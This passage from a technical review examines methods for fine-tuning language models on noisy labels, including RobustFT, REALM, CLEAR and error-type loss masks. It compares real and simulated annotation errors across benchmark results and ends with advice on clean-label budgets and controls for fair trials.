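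Suppose a company's training set gives the correct code for a spare part, but the model twice produces the code for a similar part. The checker marks this correct example as suspect too. The reviewer isn't given the original label, so it can't restore that label. If the model's confidence is high, the wrong code goes into the training set.

This second case needn't be rare. Take 1,000 four-way multiple-choice questions with 30% uniform noise and a model that answers 65.3% of them correctly, as Llama-3.1-8B does on MMLU. Using one prediction per question, and assuming that the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators', the expected counts are:

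| Given label | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right (700) | 457 | 243 |
| Wrong (300) | 35 | 265 |

Only 7% of the trusted labels are wrong, down from 30%. But almost half of the 508 suspect labels were correct, and the model had answered those questions incorrectly. If the method replaced every suspect label with the model's first answer, 312 would be wrong, up from 265. Better reasoning and retrieved examples should reduce that number, but the method also needs the confidence filter.

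### Results and ablations

The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. Besides MMLU, the tests are ARC (school science), PubMedQA (biomedical research questions), DROP (reading with arithmetic) and FPB (sentiment in financial news). Scores separated by slashes are for 30, 50 and 70% noise.

| Test | Untuned | Plain SFT | Trained on own answers | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 64.7 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
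| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 82.1 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 71.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 86.8 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 82.8 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

The gains on MMLU are 30 points over plain SFT at 70% noise, but only 2.3 to 2.9 points over the untuned model. The second comparison matters more to a developer, who wouldn't use a fine-tuned model that was worse than the original. The tables don't include fine-tuning on clean labels, so they don't show how much improvement was possible. The FPB score at 70% noise is also in doubt, because one table gives 76.2 and another gives 73.2, which would be below the untuned model's score.

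The pattern was similar for two other models. At 30% noise, RobustFT raised MMLU accuracy from 54.9% to 58.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 70.3% to 72.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

Luo and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Again the scores are for 30, 50 and 70% noise.

| Version | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| No confidence filter | 65.7 / 65.1 / 64.6 | 83.2 / 83.0 / 82.8 |
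| No checker | 65.3 / 65.0 / 64.9 | 82.7 / 82.6 / 82.2 |
| No reviewer | 68.0 / 67.7 / 67.1 | 84.5 / 84.3 / 84.0 |
| No retrieved examples | 67.7 / 67.7 / 67.0 | 84.6 / 84.1 / 83.9 |
| No reasoning answer | 67.4 / 67.2 / 66.9 | 84.1 / 83.9 / 83.6 |

Without the checker or the confidence filter, almost all the gain over the untuned model disappears. Removing any of the other three parts lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, which could be within the variation between training runs. A version that needs much less computation, with one prediction per question and a confidence filter, might therefore do nearly as well.

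They also had GPT-4o reword the instructions and tested the fine-tuned models five times. Average accuracy stayed about the same, and its standard deviation rose only slightly with more noise. This is encouraging, but like Choi's sensitivity score, average accuracy can stay the same even when the answers to individual questions change.

### The unexplained noise

Luo and colleagues don't say how they corrupted the labels. They refer to an appendix for the details, but the paper has no appendix, and the instructions for their code only include a setting for the noise rate. The missing details matter because their plain SFT results are far worse than uniform noise should produce in theory.

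PubMedQA has three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so the limit $(K-1)/K$ is 66.7%. At 50% uniform noise, an ideal model's first choice would still be right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy instead fell from 72.0% to 36.7%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 66.4% to 39.8%.

One possible reason is that the errors favoured a particular wrong answer, which lowers the limit to 50%. Another is that the models sampled their answers during testing. An ideal model that sampled would be right 70, 50 and 30% of the time at the three noise rates, and several rows of the table are fairly close to those figures. A small training set could also be the cause.

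Ghiasvand and colleagues provide a useful check, because they ran plain SFT with uniform noise that they made themselves. They simulated three annotators of different accuracy, each labelling part of the data, which gives average noise rates of about 37, 50 and 63%. These are the results for Flan-T5 Large, an older model with 780 million parameters:

| Noise rate | PIQA (2 answers, limit 50%) | PubMedQA (3 answers, limit 66.7%) |
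|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| 37% | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| 50% | 52.0 | 48.1 |
| 63% | 26.3 | 43.9 |

Results on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, closely match the theory. The model loses little accuracy at 37% noise, guesses at 50%, and has learned to pick the wrong answers at 63%. On PubMedQA, accuracy falls by 23 points at 50% noise, even though that noise rate is well below the limit. The training set had only 450 questions, and the model saw each about 28 times, so it probably memorised many of the errors. Luo and colleagues' low scores therefore don't prove that their noise wasn't uniform, but they make plain SFT a weak baseline for RobustFT.

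### How much the model teaches itself

If the checker passes only labels that match the model's own answers, every example in RobustFT's final training set has an answer that the model either agreed with or wrote. The model can then learn little from the given labels beyond what it already predicts, so some of the gain must come from training on its own more careful answers.

Simply training a model on its own answers isn't enough. One of Luo and colleagues' baselines apparently does this and ignores the given labels, since its score is the same at every noise rate. It scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below the untuned model on four tests but 7.3 points above it on FPB, perhaps because the model learned where financial analysts draw the line between neutral and positive news. On FPB at 50 and 70% noise, the baseline also beat RobustFT, so a developer would have done better to discard the given labels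 in those cases.

RobustFT's self-teaching is more selective, and comparing results at different noise rates gives a rough idea of how much it contributes. If the gain came from the given labels, it should shrink sharply when 70% of them are wrong instead of 30%. On MMLU, ARC and PubMedQA, 64 to 79% of the gain over the untuned model remains at the higher noise rate, which suggests that most of that gain comes from the model's own answers. On DROP and FPB, less than a quarter remains, so the given labels seem to matter more there. One could settle the question by running the same pipeline without the given labels and keeping only the questions on which the model's answers agree and are confident.

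### Learning how reliable each annotator is

When a dataset records who wrote each label, a model can learn whom to trust during fine-tuning. This is the idea behind REALM, which Ghiasvand and colleagues published in April 2026. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess. For annotator $i$ and a question $Q$ with $K$ possible answers, the probability of observing label $\tilde y$ is

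$$P(\tilde y \mid Q, i) = \beta_i\, P_\theta(\tilde y \mid Q) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega_i}}$$

The reliability $\beta_i$ lies between 0 (the annotator always guesses) and 1 (the annotator never guesses). Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this mixture, summed over all labels. It adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ and the annotators' scores $\omega_i$ together, so it doesn't require knowing in advance which annotators are good.

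If $p$ is the model's probability for the given label, the pull on that label's score is the cross-entropy pull, $1-p$, multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\beta_i\, p}{\beta_i\, p + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

Under the mixture, this is the probability that the annotator didn't guess. With four answers and $p = 0.01$, the weight is about 0.26 for an annotator with $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.004 for one with $\beta = 0.1$. A loss that depends only on $p$ would treat the two labels alike. REALM can still learn a surprising answer if it comes from an annotator who is usually right.

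Ghiasvand and colleagues describe $\beta_i$ as the probability of a correct label, but in their formula an annotator with $\beta_i = 0$ guesses at random, and is still right 25% of the time when there are four answers. An annotator with accuracy $a$ on questions with $K$ answers should therefore have $\beta = (a - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, or 0 if that is negative. For accuracies of 90, 50 and 10% on a four-answer science test, this gives 0.87, 0.33 and 0. REALM learned 0.82, 0.33 and 0.02, which is nearly as accurate as the formula permits, although Ghiasvand and colleagues report that it underestimates poor annotators.

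The method was tested on labels from real crowd workers, with one label per item. Flan-T5 Base, which has 250 million parameters, identified personal attacks in Wikipedia comments with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% after plain SFT. The method also raised accuracy from 63.7% to 67.8% on toxic comments and from 84.2% to 87.0% on film reviews.

When each item had several labels, REALM also beat majority voting and Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each annotator's error rates before training. On the personal attacks, REALM scored 93.5%, Dawid–Skene 91.6% and majority voting 84.9%.

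Ghiasvand and colleagues used real annotators, but selected them in a way that favoured REALM. For each dataset, they kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, for example the best and worst 150 of the 4,048 who judged attacks. A typical pool has many annotators of middling accuracy, which leaves REALM less room to improve results. On a fourth dataset, where trained annotators of similar quality labelled emotions, REALM made no difference.

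In the simulations, REALM beat plain SFT in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The largest gain was on PIQA with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. Flan-T5 Large scored 76.5% there with REALM, compared with 26.3% with plain SFT. The labels alone can't explain this, because they fit better with the two bad annotators being reliable and the good one being usually wrong. Presumably the model's knowledge from pretraining helps REALM identify the good annotator. The reliability scores also have to adjust before the model learns the errors. With a low learning rate for those scores, Flan-T5 Base got only 40.9% on PIQA, compared with 65.7% at a higher one.

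REALM gives each annotator one score for a whole task, so it can't represent someone who is reliable except on hard cases. It also needs a fixed list of answers, which rules out most instruction tuning.

### CLEAR and the choice of who rewrites

*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) describes CLEAR, a pipeline that first filters and then corrects written answers. Chen and Mueller both worked at Cleanlab, which sells data-cleaning software.

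In its filtering stage, CLEAR has the untuned model generate several answers to each prompt and measures how well they agree in meaning with the given answer. It also prompts the model to rate its confidence that the given answer is good. CLEAR combines the two measures into a confidence score, discards the lowest-scoring half of the data, and trains a copy of the model on the rest.

In the correction stage, this fine-tuned copy writes new answers to the original prompts. The untuned model compares each new answer with the original one, and CLEAR replaces the original only if the confidence that the new answer is better exceeds 0.8. The model then trains again on the corrected data.

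Chen and Mueller corrupted 20% of three training sets. They swapped answers between emails in one set and replaced answers with a random sentence from the passage in the other two, SQuAD and DROP. The table shows accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also did all the filtering and correcting.

| Training data | SQuAD | Emails | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64.5 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| Random half | 62.9 | 43.0 | 65.2 |
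| Half with the best 1-to-5 quality ratings | 78.4 | 39.7 | 73.0 |
| Half with the highest confidence | 81.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 |
| Filtered, then corrected by the fine-tuned copy | 81.9 | 56.3 | 73.0 |
| Corrected by the untuned model | 77.8 | 6.0 | 63.0 |

The filter clearly helped on SQuAD. On DROP, deleting half of the data at random raised accuracy by 8.4 points, so more than half of the filter's 14.9-point gain may not come from finding errors. Since only 20% of the answers were corrupted, deleting half of the data removed at least three intact examples for every two corrupted ones. The errors were also unusually easy to detect, because a random sentence seldom looks like an answer.

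On the email task, accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the corrections. Each email had to be sorted into one of seven themes, and the form of the reply varied with the email's length. The untuned model didn't know these conventions. It preferred its own answers to the given ones with high confidence, so its corrections removed the conventions that the training set was supposed to teach. Accuracy fell to 6%, although every output was in the required file format. The fine-tuned copy had learned the conventions from the filtered data, and its corrections raised accuracy to 56.3%.

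A copy trained on the data, by contrast, also learns any consistent error that gets past the filter. An untuned model that knows the subject could catch such an error.

### Filters that remove the wrong examples

Filtering data by a model's own judgement can give worse results than not filtering. Luo and colleagues tested a baseline in which the model selects its own training data, and it scored below plain SFT on all the data in 5 of their 15 combinations of test and noise rate. On PubMedQA with 70% noise, it scored 22.6%, compared with 32.8% without a filter. They conclude that language models can't identify noise effectively. That goes too far, because the same baseline beat plain SFT in nine combinations, by up to 15 points on ARC. In the CLEAR experiment, filtering by quality ratings also scored 3.3 points below random deletion on emails, but the scores suggest a test of only about 300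 emails, so the difference is about ten answers.

Filtering out faulty examples is most likely to remove the hard ones. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which introduced a family of models for programming, used a model to rate the correctness of training answers and discarded those with low scores. Harder problems had more errors, so the filter removed many of them. To recover them, *Seed-Coder* ran the programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing code) and had the model correct those that failed. This works because running a program gives evidence of correctness that doesn't depend on a model's rating.

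Sometimes filtering has little effect. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on answers written by other models. It compared keeping every answer, deleting the incorrect ones, and replacing the incorrect ones with reworded correct answers, and found little difference. Most experiments on long reasoning traces also suggest that filtering has little effect. Pang and colleagues' token cleaning removes parts of an answer instead of the whole example.

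### Rewriting with weak and strong models

Newer studies still report gains from rewriting. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) corrected labels written by language models, and the resulting classifiers improved by about 7%. In reinforcement learning, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* refines the reference answers during training. At noise rates from 10 to 90%, this raised scores by an average of 3.6 to 3.9% on tests similar to the training data, and by 3.3 to 4.6% on other tests.

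Weaker models seem to change too much when they correct training data. *ARHN* (2026) had models check the training data for a search system, in which each query comes with passages marked as irrelevant. Qwen3-8B relabeled an average of 3.1 passages per query as relevant and deleted another 3.9, while Qwen3-32B relabeled 1.6 and deleted 2.2. The smaller model's data also produced worse search results, so many of its extra changes were probably mistakes. A developer who relabels with a small model to save money may be adding errors, and these errors are likely to be consistent because they come from the same model.

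*MM-DataLoop* (November 2026) described an attempt to rewrite the answers in a training set of questions about images. The rewriting changed about 87% of the answers, and after inspecting the results, the team went back to the originals. They used a model only to delete examples that it judged wrong with a confidence of at least 0.9. This removed 31% of the data and raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.42 points.

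## How well the remedies hold up against simple baselines and real errors

Researchers have tested most remedies on labels that they flipped at random. These remedies help much less with errors made by annotators or language models, because those errors cluster on hard cases and resemble one another. Training on a few hundred correct labels often helps more than using an elaborate method. Most of this evidence comes from small models of BERT's generation, and nobody seems to have repeated the main comparison in full on a current large model.

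### Why random flips are easy to find

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reviews have wrong labels, and a filter flags every label that differs from the most common label for that kind of review. If the errors are random, about a tenth of each kind is mislabelled, so the most common label is correct for every kind and the filter flags exactly the 1,000 errors.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the reviews are sarcastic and that annotators mislabeled 800 of them by reading them literally. The other 200 errors are scattered over the remaining 9,000 reviews. The usual label for a sarcastic review is wrong, so the filter flags the 200 sarcastic reviews with right labels, along with the 200 scattered errors. Deleting all 400 lowers the noise rate only from 10% to 8.3%, and it makes the data worse for teaching sarcasm because every remaining sarcastic review has a wrong label. Early stopping and the loss $-p$ have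 the same weakness when many similar examples share an error.

Language models' labelling errors also follow patterns. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Llama 3 70B labelled how two words in a sentence are related, and about half of its labels were wrong. Its accuracy varied widely between classes, and it tended to confuse similar ones. Two other language models made similar mistakes, so comparing the models' labels would not have revealed many of these errors.

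### Real and simulated errors in BERT-era tests

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared uniform noise, which flips labels at random, with errors made by keyword rules. On AG News, 70% uniform noise lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.4% to 85.5%. On news headlines in Hausa, a West African language, the rules got about 50% of the labels wrong, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 47.0%. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" to headlines that named an African country or capital.

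The two datasets also differ in size. AG News had 108,000 training examples, so about 32,400 labels were still correct at 70% noise, compared with about 1,000 in the Hausa set. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model trained on the same Hausa headlines with clean labels scored 83.6%.

Four noise-handling methods helped little. With random flips, the best of them beat plain BERT with early stopping by less than 4 points. With the rules' errors, the largest gain was less than 1.5 points, and all four lowered accuracy on Hausa. Co-teaching, in which two networks choose cleaner training examples for each other, lowered Hausa accuracy from 47.0% to 31.7%. The methods may have done worse on the rules' errors because training loss made those errors much harder to distinguish from correct labels. With 70% random flips, a wrong label had a higher loss than a right one in more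 than 90% of random pairs.

*NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated errors more closely by using the same text for both. It collected six sets of labels with real errors for the names in 5,885 news sentences. For each set, it made a simulated version that matched how often each label was mistaken for each of the others but placed the errors at random. A model trained on clean labels scored an F1 of 94.0.

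| Source of the labels | Noise rate | Real errors | Simulated errors | Best of six remedies, real errors | Only sentences with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Crowd workers, using the right label if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Matching against lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 83.1 |
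| Votes by rules and older models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 75.7 |

Real errors did more harm than simulated ones in five of the six sets, although all the simulated sets had higher noise rates. The experts' errors lowered performance by 4.2 points, compared with 0.3 for simulated errors at a similar rate. About three-quarters of the experts' errors gave a name the wrong type, a kind of mistake that people repeat.

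The column of best remedies is too favourable because it shows only the method with the highest test score on each set. Averaged over the six sets, the best single method gained 1.7 points, and confident learning gained nothing. Stopping at the best possible epoch gained 0.7 points. Training only on the sentences with correct labels gained 10.3 points, so a perfect filter would be very valuable, but the existing filters gained far less.

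### Tests with newer labels and a larger model

Results on larger models are less clear. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA to judge whether an answer is supported by its source documents. The model scored an F1 of 66.3 when trained on clean labels and 63.1 when 15% of the labels were flipped at random. With real annotator errors instead, it scored 63.2 or 63.8, depending on how they chose the errors.

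The paper's introduction says that errors tied to particular examples do significant harm, unlike random ones, but its results show no significant difference between the two. The results are more believable, but they aren't conclusive, because the whole benchmark has only 3,224 answers, too few to detect a difference of half a point. There are also only two labels, so an annotator's error can't favour one wrong answer over another, which removes one of the main reasons why real errors do more harm.

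A simple baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only a carefully written prompt, scored 69.4, higher than all the fine-tuned versions. Claude is a much stronger model than Mistral-7B, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning itself, but a developer who needed a working detector would have had no reason to train one.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for filtering. BERT classifiers trained on model-written labels did worse than those trained on human labels. Discarding low-confidence labels, or combining several model-written labels for each example, recovered 60–75% of the difference.

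### Training on the clean examples

Many noise-handling methods need some clean labels for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, asked whether those labels would be more useful as training data. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on eight datasets labelled by rules and other cheap sources, using plain fine-tuning and four methods that were more elaborate.

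Without clean validation labels, no method was clearly more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Choosing settings on a noisy validation set worked no better than choosing them at random. Toner and Storkey's guarantee for noisy validation sets doesn't apply here, because labels generated by rules contain systematic errors.

Training on clean labels usually worked better than using them for validation. On three of four text classification tasks, fine-tuning with LoRA on 10 clean examples per class beat COSINE, one of the strongest noise-handling methods, which used the same examples for validation. Marking names in text sometimes took more clean data. On OntoNotes, a large dataset with 18 types of name, fine-tuning needed about 400 clean sentences to overtake COSINE, which is still only 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences COSINE trained on.

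The best simple recipe trained on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones. It matched or beat the elaborate methods, even when they got the same extra training. With 50 clean examples per class, the noisy data improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results and then tested more difficult tasks, where noisy labels remained useful for longer. The table compares training on clean labels alone with training on rule-made labels and then clean ones. The scores are accuracy, except for the contract clauses, where they are F1.

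| Task | Clean labels | Clean only | Noisy, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins, 10 classes | 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| | 401 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| | 1,607 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Voice commands, 18 classes | 127 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| | 508 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| | 2,033 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| Unfair contract clauses, 9 classes | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

On a set of bank queries with 77 classes, training on clean labels alone took more than 1,000 of them to match methods that used noisy labels. Better noisy labels also raised the number of clean labels needed. When Zhang and colleagues improved the rules for the chemistry task, that number rose from about 800 to 1,600.

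Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, come closest to repeating the comparison on larger models. A small Qwen model wrote cheap labels for several two-class tasks, and Llama 3 8B trained first on these and then on correct labels. They assumed that a cheap label costs a tenth as much as a correct one. With enough money for 257 correct labels, the best mix was 90% cheap labels, which gave 77% accuracy. The best share of cheap labels fell to 30% with enough money for 1,025 correct labels, and to zero with enough for 4,097.

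They also found weak evidence that larger models need fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a yes-or-no version of MMLU after ten examples. But it had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have needed to learn little more than the answer format.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (November 2026) supports keeping the noisy data when correct labels are scarce. It adapted hate-speech classifiers to new datasets and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. With 200 human labels alone, the average AUC was 0.765. Adding a Llama model's high-confidence labels raised it to 0.865. The human labels still helped, because some of them replaced the Llama model's errors.

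### Loss masks matched to the type of error

A developer can also use clean labels to identify the kinds of error in the data. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (August 2026) tested this on four datasets for marking names in text, each with three sets of model-written labels. Those labels missed some names, marked some text that wasn't a name, and gave some names the wrong type or boundaries.

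The method watches for words where the model being trained disagrees with the given label. It ignores some of these words by setting their weight in the loss to zero:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat y_i \neq \tilde y_i \text{ and } s_i \leq \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the given label, $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction and $s_i$ its confidence in that prediction. The threshold $\tau$ comes from splitting the confidence scores into two groups, so setting it requires no clean labels. The rule ignores disagreements where the model's confidence is low and keeps those where it is high, although a high-confidence disagreement is usually better evidence of a wrong label.

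Each mask applies this rule to one kind of disagreement. The missing-name mask covers words that the labels treat as ordinary but the model predicts are names. The wrong-name mask covers words labelled as names for which the model predicts something else. These are the average F1 scores for DistilBERT over the three sets of labels:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Missing-name mask | Wrong-name mask | Best of six masks |
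|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 69.6 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 58.7 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 59.5 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 62.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.5 |

The reported gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points are for the best mask on each dataset. Using the missing-name mask on every dataset, which the study recommends as a default, would have raised scores by about 0.65 points on average. The wrong-name mask would have lowered the score on OntoNotes by 2.1 points, and masking every kind of disagreement with a single threshold lowered the score on BC5CDR by 5.2 points.

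In 9 of the 12 sets of labels, the best mask targeted the most common type of error, which is good evidence for matching the mask to the error. In practice, though, the method needs some clean labels to identify the most common type. Generalised cross-entropy, which treats all errors alike, stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary cross-entropy on every dataset.

These gains are small compared with the gain from correct labels. In the study, fine-tuning on clean labels instead of model-written ones raised F1 by 9 to 17 points. On three of the four datasets, prompting a large model to mark the names also worked better than fine-tuning a smaller model on model-written labels.

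### Spending 500 checks on 10,000 examples

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled examples, about 1,000 of them wrong, and can check only 500. A random sample of 500 would contain about 50 errors.

Using the 500 checked examples for validation helps little if the errors are random. At 90% accuracy, a score on these examples has a standard error of 1.3 points. On a task with two possible labels, a score on 1,000 unchecked examples is almost as precise, with a standard error of 1.5 points after correcting for the noise. Clean validation labels help much more if the errors are consistent.

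For training, putting 50 corrected labels back into the data lowers the noise rate only from 10% to 9.5%. By the two-label rule, that raises the dataset's value from about 6,400 clean examples to 6,560. Training on the 500 alone would be a mistake in this case because it would discard most of that value.

Training on the 500 checked examples last could do more, but the benefit depends on which examples are checked. *Weaker Than You Think* found that this final stage works best when about half of the clean labels contradict the noisy ones, and much less well when more than 70% agree. In a random sample from this dataset, 90% would agree. If the developer instead checks 500 examples that a filter has flagged, and half of those are wrong, the developer can correct 250 errors and lower the noise rate to 7.5%. But a filter can miss consistent errors entirely, as with the sarcastic reviews. Checking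 250 flagged and 250 random examples would find about 150 errors and still give the developer a random sample of the whole dataset.

The 50 errors in a random sample also roughly show which types of error are common. If 60% of them are missing names, the standard error of that share is 7 points, which is small enough to identify the main problem. If two types made up 40% and 30%, the sample would be too small to tell which is more common. With many classes, it is far too small to estimate how often each label is replaced by each other label, since 77 classes allow 5,852 different confusions.

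The best outcome would be to find a consistent error. If one topic makes up 2% of the data and all its labels are wrong, about 10 of the 50 errors found will come from it, and a careful reader should notice. The developer could then correct all 200 examples on that topic, four times as many errors as the checks found.

A fair contest between the three uses would need a fully checked dataset, from which researchers reveal only 500 correct labels to each method.

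| Use of the 500 | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Validation | Settings chosen on the checked labels beat settings chosen on unchecked ones, and also beat noisy-then-clean training with fixed settings |
| Training | Noisy-then-clean training beats the best model chosen by validation |
| Estimating error types | A mask or correction based on the errors found beats noisy-then-clean training on the same 500 |

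The developer in this example can't run that comparison, because reliably detecting a 2-point difference could take another 1,800 checked test examples. A sensible default is to look for patterns in the errors, fix any that recur, and then train on the 500 checked examples last. One set of checks can serve both purposes, since reading the errors takes little extra work once someone has checked the examples. The same examples can't also be used for validation, because the model would score too well on answers it had trained on.

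### Controls for a fair trial

A remedy can look far better than it is when a trial compares it only with plain SFT on noisy data. Each of these controls rules out a different mistake.

| Control | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| The untuned model | Calling a method an improvement when it only avoids damage from training |
| SFT on clean data | Blaming errors for changes that fine-tuning causes anyway |
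| Equal compute | Crediting the method for extra training, model calls or tuning |
| Several seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for a better method |
| Paraphrased prompts | Missing brittleness that one fixed wording doesn't reveal |
| Prompts with cues from the suspect data | Missing bad behaviour that appears only in the context of the errors |

Comparing a remedy with the untuned model matters because a large gain over plain SFT can shrink to a few points over the original model, as it did for RobustFT. But the comparison is unfair if the untuned model loses points for not answering in the expected format. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, untuned GPT-2 scored 0.1% on two-way sentiment and Llama-2 scored 1.1%, when guessing would give about 50%. The models evidently weren't producing valid labels, so these scores are a poor measure of how well they could classify sentiment.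 A few solved examples in the prompt would give a better baseline.

Clean-data SFT should use the same prompts as the noisy version, with only the targets corrected. The difference between their results shows how much a remedy could gain. If a remedy needs clean labels for any purpose, the trial should include a model trained on the noisy data and then on those same clean labels, as *Weaker Than You Think* recommends.

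The baseline should get as much training compute and as many hyperparameter trials as the remedy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on AG News, co-teaching took about 5 hours, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training. If the remedy uses a large model to relabel data, those calls count toward its compute, and the comparison should also include using the large model directly for the task.

Smaller gains take more seeds to detect. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, each method needs about eight seeds for a 1-point gain to be twice its standard error. Researchers should measure this standard deviation on models trained on noisy data, not clean data.

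Paraphrase tests should compare answers question by question, and tests with cues should copy the topics, templates and formats of the suspect data.

All six controls depend on a test set with correct labels. Chen and colleagues found that a prompted detector got an F1 of 92.9 when scored against labels written by a language model, but 69.2 against labels that people had checked.
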